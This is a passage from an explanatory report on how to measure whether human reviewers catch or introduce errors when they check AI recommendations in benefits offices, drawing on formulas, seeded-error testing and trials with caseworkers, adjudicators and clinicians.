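*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and notes that human intervention carries its own risks. It treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an observer looks for a signal among noise and can either miss a real signal or report one that isn't there. A fair test counts both mistakes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same approach to inaccurate and unfair outputs.

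A benefits office needs only three quantities to measure whether review works. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Let h be the detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. Let f be the wrongful override rate, the share of right recommendations that she changes to something wrong.

If nobody reviews anything, the share of wrong decisions is e. Review removes e × h of those errors and adds (1 − e) × f new ones. The error rate after review is therefore

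e − (e × h) + ((1 − e) × f)

and review reduces errors only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f.

The formula assumes that every override of a wrong recommendation produces the right result. This is true for yes-or-no questions, since the opposite of a wrong refusal is a right award, but it may not be true for amounts. A caseworker who correctly rejects a proposed $310 a week may replace it with $290 when the claimant is legally entitled to $340. If one in five of her replacements is wrong in this way, only four-fifths of the wrong recommendations she overrides count towards h.

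The comparison also covers only review against no review, so it does not show whether the office would do better without the system. Finding that out requires measuring how staff decide unaided. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) does this for reviewers who check requests for court rulings against people who have not answered a lawsuit. The study counts over-reliance only where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the same point right. Assisted reviewers caught most of the tool's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost through over-reliance.

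### Forty cases in a day

Suppose Ruth's adjudicator must review 40 recommendations in a seven-hour day. That gives her 10.5 minutes for each if she has no breaks, phone calls or meetings. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, she will see two wrong ones among the 40.

When e is 5%, there are 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, so the condition becomes h > 19 × f. If she wrongly changes 2% of the right recommendations, she must correct more than 38% of the wrong ones to reduce total errors. If she wrongly changes 5%, she must correct more than 95%. Above about 5.3%, the office would have more errors with her than without her, even if she corrected every wrong recommendation.

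The more accurate the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to correct more errors than she introduces. Let h be the share of wrong recommendations she corrects and f the share of right ones she changes. If one recommendation in five is wrong, h must exceed 4 × f. If one in a hundred is wrong, h must exceed 99 × f, so changing just over 1% of the right ones introduces more errors than she could correct, even if she catches every wrong one. Her attention is also likely to fall as errors become rare. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes this loss of vigilance as well documented.

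Whether 10.5 minutes is enough depends on what she has to check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports timings from a US state where experienced staff recheck food-benefit cases before any money goes out. Checking only income took them under five minutes a case, and a broader check took about seven and a half in timing exercises. By that standard, 10.5 minutes allows a fairly thorough look at the file. But those reviewers sent each error back to the original caseworker, so the timings don't include fixing it.

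To review Ruth's claim properly, the adjudicator would have to open the photograph, read the messages, put them to the employer and write new reasons. If she spends 45 minutes correcting each of the two wrong cases, she has 330 minutes left for the other 38, or under nine minutes each. Each error she finds leaves less time to find others, and she can finish on time more easily if she finds none.

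Chohlas-Wood's own study simulates different ways to choose cases for rechecking, and it shows how little agencies know about these rates. It assumes that a reviewer who searches one part of a case corrects the errors there half the time, and that a reviewer who checks a specific problem flagged by AI corrects a real error 80% of the time. No check in the model creates a new error, so f is effectively zero. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, a reviewer who corrected half of them would add more errors than she removed if she wrongly changed more than about 2.6% of the right ones.

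### Weighing a wrongful refusal against an overpayment

The formula so far gives every error equal weight. An agency may decide that refusing someone who qualifies does more harm than paying someone who doesn't, because a person wrongly refused can lose her home. Suppose the agency considers one wrongful refusal as bad as five wrongful payments, and that 5% of recommendations to refuse and 5% of recommendations to pay are wrong.

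When the system proposes a refusal, a successful correction prevents the more serious mistake and a wrongful override causes the less serious one, so the adjudicator needs h to exceed only 3.8 × f. When the system proposes a payment, the reverse is true, and h must exceed 95 × f.

An adjudicator might correct half of the wrong recommendations and wrongly change 2% of the right ones. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, then in 1,000 proposed refusals she approves payments to 25 people who qualify and 19 who don't. If a wrongful payment counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal as five, she prevents 125 units and causes 19. In 1,000 proposed payments, she stops 25 wrongful payments but refuses 19 people who qualify, so she prevents 25 units and causes 95. With the same accuracy, she reduces harm by 106 units in the first group and increases it by 70 in the second.

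An office that accepted this weighting would let a caseworker reverse a refusal on her own, but require a second opinion before she changed a proposed payment to a refusal. The office in the legal example put its safeguard on the wrong decision by requiring a manager's approval only for reversing a refusal.

The number five is a value judgement that cannot be derived from evidence. It may also be too simple, because the claimant also bears much of the cost of an overpayment if the agency reclaims it after they have spent it on rent. Official statistics also contain weights, which are usually unstated. The payment error rate for US food benefits is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits issued, so a dollar underpaid counts the same as a dollar overpaid. Wrongly refused households do not count at all, because auditors sample only households receiving benefits. From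 October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of the benefits, which gives them a strong reason to reduce the errors that the rate includes.

### Why an override rate proves nothing by itself

When agencies publish anything about their reviewers, it is usually how often the reviewers override the system's recommendations. That rate, (e × h) + ((1 − e) × f), combines overrides that help with overrides that harm.

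Imagine two reviewers who each handle 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Each changes 100 recommendations, an override rate of 5%. The first changes exactly the wrong ones and leaves no errors. The second picks at random, and happens to correct five wrong recommendations and make 95 right ones wrong. After her review, 190 decisions are wrong, nearly twice as many as without it.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. According to an external audit mentioned in the EDPS paper, police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS reasonably treats such agreement as grounds to ask whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. But if one recommendation in twenty was wrong, officers who judged every case correctly would also have agreed 95% of the time. Records of how often benefits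 caseworkers override recommendations need the same caution.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three experiments and recommends that evaluators separately measure how people respond to correct and incorrect outputs. Reviewers' confidence is not a substitute for these measurements. In one of the experiments, showing participants the AI's prediction improved their accuracy, but adding an explanation increased only their confidence.

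Even an accurate measure of how many AI errors reviewers catch can mislead if nobody also measures how often they accept correct advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two ways of combining people with AI across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In the first, a person gives an answer, sees the AI's advice and may change their mind. In the second, a person and the AI answer independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. When the AI was wrong and the first person's answer differed from it, people in the first arrangement rejected its advice 80% of the time, against 47% for the tiebreakers in the second. But people in the first arrangement adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time. Because correct advice was much more common than incorrect advice, the second arrangement was more accurate overall. An evaluator who looked only at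 errors caught would therefore choose the less accurate arrangement.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), tests of oversight could range from simple checklists to expensive measurements of how well it works. A checklist can confirm that an adjudicator has authority, training and a login for the document store. Testing whether she catches errors requires giving her recommendations that contain known errors.

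Reviewers could be tested the way airport security tests its X-ray operators. The EDPS paper describes Threat Image Projection, which adds realistic but fake weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable moments. The operator learns at once whether she spotted each one, so the tests also train her and keep her alert.

A benefits office can do something similar with closed claims. Experienced adjudicators first agree on the right decision for each claim. The office then removes the names, attaches a correct recommendation to most claims and seeds an error in the rest, for example by leaving out a photograph like Ruth's. Reviewers work through the set under their usual targets. The share of seeded errors they correct estimates h, and the share of correct recommendations they wrongly change estimates f.

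Seeded errors must never reach real clients. An X-ray operator who misses a fake image of a knife endangers nobody, but an adjudicator who misses a seeded error in Ruth's live claim wrongly refuses her, and a promise to reverse the refusal next week is little help when her rent is due in twelve days. The test therefore needs a copy of the system that cannot send letters, stop payments or write to anyone's record. An office could also put invented claimants in the ordinary queue, with the same restrictions, but real claimants would then wait longer.

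About 96 seeded errors are enough to estimate the detection rate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The standard formula for the sample size is 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ 0.1², where p is the true detection rate. The result is largest, about 96, when p is one half. If reviewers correct 60 of the 96 errors, the estimated rate is 62.5%, with a plausible range of about 53% to 72%. Halving the margin to five points would take four times as many errors, about 384.

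Reading the 96 cases with errors would take nearly 17 hours at 10.5 minutes each, but they must be mixed with correct recommendations. If half the test cases are wrong, reviewers will soon notice and start to suspect everything, and the office will overestimate how many errors they catch in normal work. To keep errors at a realistic 5%, the office needs 1,920 cases, or 48 days of one reviewer's work. Twenty-four reviewers could finish in two days each.

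The larger set also gives a more precise estimate of f, which matters because the break-even point is 19 × f, so any error in f is multiplied by 19. If the office used only 96 correct recommendations and reviewers wrongly overrode two of them, the true wrongful override rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 7%. The detection rate needed to break even could then be as low as about 5%, or above 100%, which is unattainable. With the 1,824 correct recommendations in the full set, an observed rate of 2% would put the break-even point between about 26% and 50%.

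These figures treat each answer as independent. If some reviewers catch every error and others catch none, the estimate for the office is less precise than the formula indicates. In the two-day test, each reviewer sees about four seeded errors, so the result measures the office's performance but gives almost no information about any one reviewer.

Choosing which errors to seed is harder. Staff can seed only mistakes they have thought of, and a reviewer who catches every missing photograph may still accept a misread date. It is better to model the seeded errors on ones auditors have found in real cases. The claims experts agree on may also be the easy ones. Two competent adjudicators can disagree about whether understaffing gave Ruth good cause, and an office that leaves such claims out of the test will learn nothing about the decisions its staff find hardest. People who know they are being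 tested also tend to take more care. *Due Process on Hold* mentions that the US tax agency once used "mystery-shopper" calls to evaluate its phone service, but the questions were artificial.

### Second reviews, first decisions and time logs

In a blind second review, a second adjudicator decides a real claim without seeing the AI recommendation or the first decision. The EDPS paper contrasts two forms of the "four-eyes" check. In the sequential form, the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision and may be swayed by it. In the parallel form, both decide independently, which avoids that influence.

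When the two adjudicators disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't prove that both are right, since both will miss the evidence in a photograph that neither can open. The state auditors who check food-benefit payments go further by re-examining the file, interviewing the household again and collecting new information. An office could do the same for a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. If possible, it should do this before the decisions take effect. The EDPS points out that later sampling finds harm that has already happened and doesn't help people whose cases aren't sampled.

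An office can also ask the reviewer to record her own decision before she sees the recommendation. If Ruth's adjudicator writes "pay" and changes it to "refuse" after seeing the proposed refusal, the record shows that the recommendation led her to replace a correct decision with a wrong one. The record would also show when a correct recommendation led her to fix a mistake. Sterz and colleagues expect deciding first to reduce anchoring, the tendency to judge a case in light of the first answer one sees.

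The method takes nearly as much time as deciding without the system, so an office might use it for one case in twenty, chosen at random. It may also change the behaviour it measures. Participants in *Beyond AI advice* gave their own answer first and then rejected most correct advice that contradicted it. The figures do not show whether answering first made them do so, but an office that made everyone decide first could replace some over-reliance with under-reliance.

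Time logs are the least expensive measure. The case system records when a reviewer opens the file, which attachments she views and when she confirms the result. These records can prove that a review did not happen. If the adjudicator confirmed Ruth's refusal after 40 seconds and never opened the photograph, she did not weigh what was in it. But a long review time is not proof of a review, since the file may stay open while the reviewer does something else. Logs also lose their value if managers turn them into targets, because a reviewer who knows that her manager checks for opened attachments can open them all without reading them.

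## Randomised trials with benefits staff

Two research teams have run randomised trials in which benefits staff used AI on realistic cases. In Los Angeles, charity caseworkers answered questions about food benefits with a chatbot's advice on the screen. The researchers controlled how much of that advice was wrong, which makes this the only one of the two trials that resembles a seeded-error test. In Colorado, unemployment adjudicators drafted questions to claimants and employers, using a language model in some weeks but not in others.

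### Chatbot advice with planted errors

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from more than 30 nonprofits between May and July 2025 (*LLMs in social services*, 2026). These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. They had about four years' experience on average. Caseworkers in such nonprofits may deal with a dozen or more programmes, so few can become experts in any one.

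The questions came from federal audit records of the mistakes that government staff make in food-benefit cases, such as disregarding income that a client has reported. GPT-4 drafted them, professional auditors from two states revised them, and at least two auditors confirmed each answer. Every participant answered 45 multiple-choice questions, each with a card of basic facts about an invented client. One question asked whether the client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which is allowed for a client over 60 who receives social security but not for a younger client without a disability.

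The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer the questions without help. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside every question, which appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had generated the suggestions beforehand with two OpenAI models. For each question, they kept the most helpful right answer and, if the models had produced one, the most plausible wrong answer. This let them choose how many of each participant's 45 suggestions would be wrong. Nineteen people received no wrong suggestions, eight received 21 (leaving 53% of their suggestions right), and the rest received a number in between.

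Caseworkers without chatbot advice answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. Those whose chatbot advice was 53% to 73% accurate scored 8 percentage points higher on average. The gain was 24 points with advice that was 80% to 93% accurate, and 27 points with advice that was 96% to 100% accurate.

The effect of a suggestion on accuracy depended heavily on whether it was correct. For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a correct and an incorrect suggestion. Caseworkers answered 38% of these correctly with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with an incorrect one. Incorrect suggestions did the most damage on the easiest questions, where they cut accuracy from 75% to 30%. Gosciak and colleagues describe this as a reduction of two-thirds, but the percentages in their chart give 60%.

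An adviser who knows how long Ruth Keller has to appeal could therefore still give her the wrong date after consulting a chatbot, when answering from memory would have helped her more.

Caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. When they estimated after the test what share of its suggestions had been correct, their estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with the true share, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They followed the chatbot's advice about equally often however accurate it was. Caseworkers who had agreed with it more often earlier in the test were more likely to agree with it again. In a charity whose staff behaved like this, the override rate would mostly reflect their habits, so managers who monitored it would get little warning if the chatbot became less accurate.

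Caseworkers typically took about as long per question with suggestions (37 seconds) as without (38 seconds). Those with suggestions had more to read in that time, so they can't have done much extra checking. They were free to reject the suggestions but had little to check them against, because the researchers had asked everyone not to use Google, other chatbots or similar tools.

The same rule probably made the unaided caseworkers perform worse than they would in their normal work. Nearly half of the participants said they used Google at work more than once a day.

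### How accurate advice must be before it helps

The results for right and wrong advice make it possible to calculate how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps. Let a be the share of advice that is right. Let C be caseworkers' accuracy without help, R their accuracy after right advice and W their accuracy after wrong advice. With the chatbot, their overall accuracy is

(a × R) + ((1 − a) × W).

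The chatbot helps if this is greater than C, which means that

a > (C − W) ÷ (R − W).

For easy questions, the calculation is (75 − 29.7) ÷ (85.4 − 29.7), or 45.3 ÷ 55.7, which is about 81%. The table uses the same formula for all three levels of difficulty, with the accuracy figures that Gosciak and colleagues report for the 35 questions.

| Difficulty | Questions | No advice (C) | Right advice (R) | Wrong advice (W) | Advice helps if accuracy exceeds |
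|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

Caseworkers usually know the answers to easy questions, so correct advice improves their accuracy only slightly, while wrong advice can lower it a lot. They already get many hard questions wrong, so wrong advice does little harm there. By this calculation, even a chatbot that is wrong four times in five would slightly improve their answers to hard questions.

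The easy figure rests on only four questions and could be quite inaccurate, though it stays fairly similar when the calculation excludes inattentive participants. The researchers included an instruction that people would miss if they skimmed, and 37% missed it. Among the 79 people who followed it, the three thresholds are 86%, 55% and 16%.

The participants' total scores provide another check on the formula. If it is right, each extra percentage point of chatbot accuracy should add R − W, or about 0.54 points, to a caseworker's score. The researchers fitted a straight line to the actual scores, which rises by 0.57 points per percentage point. The line crosses the unaided score at a chatbot accuracy of about 48%, just below that of the worst chatbot in the trial. This threshold is an average over all 45 questions, so it can't replace the separate thresholds.

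Outside the trial, caseworkers with access to a policy manual would answer more questions correctly without the chatbot, which would raise the threshold. They would also catch more of the chatbot's mistakes, which would lower it.

A charity can compare these thresholds with the accuracy of the real chatbot that inspired the trial, which Nava, a company that builds software for government services, developed for caseworkers in Los Angeles. The chatbot answered 85% of the trial's questions correctly in multiple-choice form, but only 76% when the researchers asked them as open questions, as a caseworker normally would. On easy questions, advice that was 85% accurate would raise caseworkers' accuracy from 75% to 77%, while advice that was 76% accurate would lower it from 75% to 72%. On hard questions, advice that was 76% accurate would raise their accuracy from 22% to 55%.

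The chatbot is probably more accurate on easy questions than on hard ones, so these sums may be too pessimistic about the easy ones. To find out, a charity would need to know how accurate the chatbot is on the questions its staff already answer well, not just its overall score.

A small average gain can also hide considerable harm. If caseworkers use a chatbot that is 85% accurate to help answer 1,000 easy questions, its right advice produces about 88 more correct answers, while its wrong advice turns about 68 correct answers into wrong ones. The charity sees a net gain of 20 correct answers, but about 68 clients are worse off than if their caseworker had not used the chatbot.

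Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility, and should look up and cite the rules instead. This is sensible if they have time. If they don't, the restriction could backfire, because consequential questions can also be hard, and caseworkers who had to answer the hard questions from memory were right less than a quarter of the time. Staff's accuracy without the chatbot therefore matters as much as the stakes when deciding which questions to restrict.

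### Good advice that caseworkers did not take

Wrong advice greatly reduced caseworkers' accuracy, but they also ignored much of the correct advice. In the group with the most accurate chatbots, about 98% of the suggestions were right, yet caseworkers answered only 76% of the questions correctly. On hard questions, caseworkers given perfect advice scored 65%, though copying every suggestion would have scored 100%. Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a much larger problem than over-reliance if chatbots keep improving.

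On the 35 questions with both correct and incorrect suggestions, the detection rate was 18.5% and the wrongful override rate was 27%. By the general formula for whether review reduces errors, these caseworkers would have done better than someone who copied every suggestion only if more than 59% of the suggestions had been wrong. The caseworkers were more accurate with the chatbot than without it, but at any realistic error rate they would have been more accurate still if they had accepted all its suggestions.

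It is less clear that caseworkers' accuracy levels off, as the word "plateau" implies. The researchers see a gap between chatbots' and caseworkers' accuracy opening when chatbots are around 80% accurate. The best group of chatbots scored about 11 points higher than the middle group, while the caseworkers they advised scored only 3 points higher. But the middle group had just 17 participants, and a straight line fits the scores about as well as a division into three groups. On a straight line, the gap widens steadily because every two additional correct suggestions produce only about one additional correct answer.

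The researchers attribute the shortfall to a lack of trust, but the trial did not test this directly. Some participants may not have been paying attention, although those who missed the hidden instruction did not score significantly lower. Others may have been reasonably cautious. On average, participants thought that 76% of the suggestions were right. Someone who believes that and has no manual to consult has some reason to prefer their own answer when they feel sure of it.

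The right remedy depends on the explanation. If the problem is trust, telling caseworkers how accurate the chatbot is might help. If they can't check its answers, they need the text of the rule, and the researchers are now studying whether quoting policy documents improves accuracy. A general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes could make matters worse by making staff less likely to follow correct advice too, while urging them to trust it would also lead them to follow more of its wrong advice.

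### Fourteen weeks with a real chatbot

In the trial, suggestions appeared on every question whether or not the caseworker wanted one. Nava also ran a 14-week pilot in which 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County could consult its chatbot in their ordinary work. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report the results in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. Nava published the report and employs its first two authors, so it had an interest in a good result, though the academics who led the randomised trial also co-wrote it.

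About 65% of the caseworkers used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time. The pilot compared caseworkers who had the chatbot with a group who didn't, but didn't assign them at random, so other differences between the groups could affect the comparison. The chatbot seemed to make the rules easier to learn and less stressful to apply. Because the sample was small and few caseworkers answered the final survey, Chen and colleagues call this evidence promising but inconclusive. The later summary in Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* omits this caution and states that the tool reduced learning costs.

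The report's most prominent figure is a 40% average improvement in accuracy. This appears to come from the randomised trial and to be a relative increase. Across chatbots of all qualities in the trial, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points from a base of 49%, a relative gain of about 44%. A manager who read "40%" as 40 percentage points would expect almost twice the benefit seen in the trial.

Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports why caseworkers did or didn't use the chatbot. Some forgot about it because they checked benefits only once or twice a month. Others preferred official websites, worried that the rules might be out of date, or felt they already knew the answer. This last reason is reassuring given the thresholds, because if people consult the chatbot only when they are stuck, they use it mainly on questions where even fairly inaccurate advice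 helps. But caseworkers who feel sure of an answer can still be wrong. Some also used the chatbot to double-check steps and documents before advising a client, and a wrong reply could then lead them to change something they had right.

Unlike the suggestions in the trial, the pilot chatbot's answers linked to their sources. Caseworkers said the links made them trust the chatbot more than a broad Google search. That trust is useful only if the answer is right, and the trial provides no evidence that caseworkers can judge whether it is without opening the source.

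Citizens Advice, a British advice charity, built a chatbot called Caddy in Greater Manchester to support its advisers. Supervisors, rather than the advisers themselves, review every draft reply, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025). Supervisors are more likely than a trainee to recognise a wrong answer, but Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes a shortage of experienced supervisors as a bottleneck that the chatbot should relieve. As with Nevada's draft rulings, the time saved depends on how long each check takes. An experiment like the one in Los Angeles, with supervisors as participants, could measure how many wrong drafts they catch.

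### Drafting questions in Colorado

In the Colorado trial, Magesh and colleagues asked eight adjudicators, the officials who decide claims, to draft follow-up questions on 200 unemployment claims. In every claim, as in Ruth's, the worker had quit. An adjudicator could also decide that a claim needed no further questions. The claims had already been processed, so the trial could not delay or deny anyone's benefit.

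The adjudicators worked on ten claims a week, alternating between a week with the AI tool and a week without it, starting with one or the other at random. This crossover design compares each adjudicator mainly with themselves, which matters because adjudicators vary a great deal and eight people are too few for the differences to cancel out. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. The trial produced 788 drafts.

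The crossover design could have hidden a benefit of the tool. Someone who learns from the tool in the first week to ask about witnesses may remember to do so in the second, when working without it. This would improve the unaided drafts and shrink the difference between them and the aided ones.

The state required all claim data to stay inside its own secure system, so the researchers could not use commercial models hosted elsewhere. They took a small open model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, and trained it further on 46,000 examples from claims handled by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. A larger model had first corrected the grammar in these examples and made vague questions more specific.

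Six quality-assurance staff and senior managers then judged the drafts. For each comparison, they read the claim and chose which of two sets of questions they would rather send to a real person. They did not know whether an adjudicator, the model or both had written each set, so their opinions of AI could not easily influence the result. They also judged some drafts that the model had written alone and the questions that the state had originally sent.

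All eight adjudicators rated the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Half thought it saved them time, but the average saving was four seconds per claim, which could easily be due to chance. The graders showed no clear preference between drafts written with and without the tool. An agency that relied on a staff survey would have had good reason to buy a tool that made no measurable difference to speed or average quality.

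The adjudicators' comments help explain the lack of time savings. On simple claims, the tool quickly confirmed that there was little to ask, but these claims took only a few minutes anyway. On complicated claims, the tool saved adjudicators time on drafting, but they spent that time editing the model's questions to focus on the facts that mattered.

The tool increased the average length of the questionnaires from 3.8 questions to 4.3. Adjudicators followed up with claimants on 87% of claims with or without the tool. An extra question may bring out a decisive fact or just give claimants more to answer while they wait for money.

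Two adjudicators may have benefited more than the others. They said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed, and they asked 1.1 more questions on average when using it. Graders clearly preferred the other adjudicators' drafts to theirs without the tool, but the gap disappeared with it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that such a tool could make decisions depend less on which adjudicator a claimant gets, and might particularly help inexperienced staff.

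The evidence for this comes from two people. The researchers also grouped the adjudicators by what they said about the tool after using it, rather than by years of experience or a drafting test taken beforehand. A trial that deliberately recruited new adjudicators would show whether the pattern holds.

Magesh and colleagues also looked for over-reliance and under-reliance and found no evidence of either. Adjudicators sent the model's first draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded almost all of it 1% of the time. The graders strongly preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones, so the editing was worthwhile. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial does not measure how often adjudicators catch them. An unchanged draft may have been excellent, or it may have left out the question about staffing that would have led Ruth to mention her messages.

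### The missing backlog

In 54% of the Colorado comparisons, the graders preferred the model's own drafts to the questions that the state had actually sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. This suggests that the model was better than normal practice, so it is puzzling that giving the same model to adjudicators did not improve their work.

The likely reason is that the adjudicators in the trial were already doing better than normal practice. Graders preferred the drafts adjudicators wrote without AI to the original questions by 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The participants, whom the agency selected, may have been unusually skilled. They may have taken more care because they knew they were in a trial. Or their working conditions may have been better, since they had no backlog and could see the relevant information about each claim on one screen.

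The trial can't separate these explanations, but the last matters most in practice. If more time and better access to the case file improved the questions about as much as the model did, an agency could get much of the benefit without AI by hiring more adjudicators or redesigning its screens.

The researchers, however, think the tool would probably improve quality in practice, especially during a surge of claims, when agencies hire many inexperienced people. Their argument has some merit, because if adjudicators under pressure write worse questions than the model, even an unedited draft would be an improvement. But the researchers compared the model's questions with the historical questionnaires in only 90 pairs, and the preference for the model was not statistically significant by conventional standards (p = 0.1). They write that the model "significantly outperformed" the questionnaires,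 but this result is only tentative evidence that it did better.

Backlog pressure could also change how people use the tool. In the trial, adjudicators had time to edit the drafts, and their edits improved them. With 200 claims waiting, they might send far more than 22% of the drafts unchanged, and quality would then depend more on the model alone. Unedited drafts might still be better than what a rushed adjudicator writes unaided, but the trial didn't test this because nobody in it was rushed.

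A further trial could test this by varying the workload as well as access to the tool. Each adjudicator would spend some weeks with a normal queue and others with a reduced one, using the tool in half the weeks of each kind. Some of the drafts should omit an important question, so that researchers could see whether adjudicators notice when they are short of time. The agency would again have to use past claims.

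### Stronger models and the effect on clients

No published trial seems to have repeated either experiment with the much stronger models of 2026. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions, which is responsible for benefits, gave more than 3,500 staff access to Microsoft's Copilot from October 2024. It evaluated time saved, job satisfaction and the quality of work. Copilot is a general office assistant, so those measures don't show whether staff would catch a mistake in a recommendation about someone's claim.

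The age of the models matters less in the Los Angeles trial, because the researchers set the accuracy of the advice. A better chatbot corresponds to the upper end of their scale, where caseworkers still did not use much of the correct advice. But the trial measured only the effect of mistakes made by 2024 models, and newer models may make different, perhaps more convincing, mistakes. The multiple-choice questions also gave participants a short list containing the right answer, which caseworkers don't have when they see a client in an office.

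The Colorado result depends much more on the model. A stronger model might write questions that need less editing, saving time on complicated claims. Its questions could equally be so polished that adjudicators stop looking for what is missing. The trial can't show which would happen because it used a small model from 2024.

Neither trial followed real clients. The Los Angeles researchers measured how many answers were right, not whether more eligible families received food benefits, which they note also depends on many other things. The Colorado graders chose the questions they would rather send, but nobody sent them. Magesh and colleagues propose that future studies measure the number of rounds of questions, the time to a decision and the rate of appeals. For Ruth, the number of rounds could matter most. Her text messages may reach the adjudicator before the rent is due if the first questionnaire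 asks whom she told about the staffing, but they probably won't if that question comes only in a second round.

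## Experiments on time pressure, case information and the power to amend

The Colorado trial could not separate the effect of having no backlog from that of having all the information on one screen. An experiment that changes only one working condition can separate such effects, but researchers have run few of these in benefits offices. Most of the evidence comes instead from pathologists working under a time limit, employment counsellors, college admissions officers, and students in Switzerland predicting American teenagers' maths results.

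### Working against a deadline

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Both times, half of the images had a time limit. The estimates came from a working detection model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

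The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a level that matters for genetic testing. They then looked for cases in which an expert had been right alone but was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. These made up about 7% of all assisted estimates. The time limit made the experts' errors in these cases larger, but it did not make the cases more common.

This is only weak evidence that people catch as many wrong recommendations when they are rushed. If every expert judged every image, 7% is about 39 cases, split between the timed and untimed images. A 50% increase could easily go unnoticed in numbers that small. The 7% also understates how often experts accepted wrong advice, because the total includes images on which the AI was right. But some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI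 to show how many.

The experts did rely more on the AI under time pressure. Researchers often measure reliance on a number by the weight of advice. If I is a person's own estimate, A is the advice and F is the final answer, the weight is

(F − I) ÷ (A − I).

Suppose an adjudicator would award Ruth Keller $340 a week, sees a proposal of $300 and settles on $320. The adjudicator has moved halfway towards the proposal, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean ignoring the proposal, and 1 would mean copying it. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model based on the same idea and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own. The AI's influence grew under the time limit, but the expert's estimate still counted for slightly more.

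People may be sensible to rely more on advice when rushed, because their own judgement gets worse. In *The PERFORM Study*, resident doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology answered questions about clinical scenarios without AI advice. They got 73% right with unlimited time and 50% with a time limit. A doctor who is right half the time has good reason to follow a tool that is right two-thirds of the time, even if she would do better on her own with unlimited time. In the pathology experiment, AI support reduced the loss of overall accuracy under time pressure. In a benefits office with tight targets, a tool might therefore improve average accuracy while doing more harm to the people it makes wrong recommendations about.

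Earlier experiments on deadlines had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and a 2022 study in which they relied on it less. In another 2022 experiment, in which people predicted students' performance with help from an AI, time limits made it harder for them to adjust their predictions away from the AI's. The effect of a deadline probably depends on how long it takes to check the advice.

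That is a reason to be cautious about applying the pathology result to benefits work. A hurried pathologist makes a less precise estimate but still sees the whole image, whereas a hurried adjudicator may never open Ruth's photograph, the decisive evidence. A shorter deadline could therefore reduce detection much more in a benefits office. It might make no difference to a simple check, such as whether recorded wages exceed a threshold.

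### Long runs of cases

No published experiment seems to have varied the caseload of reviewers who receive AI advice, so the effect of caseload on detection is unknown.

Dratsch and colleagues' study of 27 radiologists comes closest, because it began with a run of correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard category, with a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

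Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. The inexperienced radiologists' rate is close to the 18.5% detection rate for the Los Angeles caseworkers. In the pathology experiment, too, longer-serving experts relied less on the AI.

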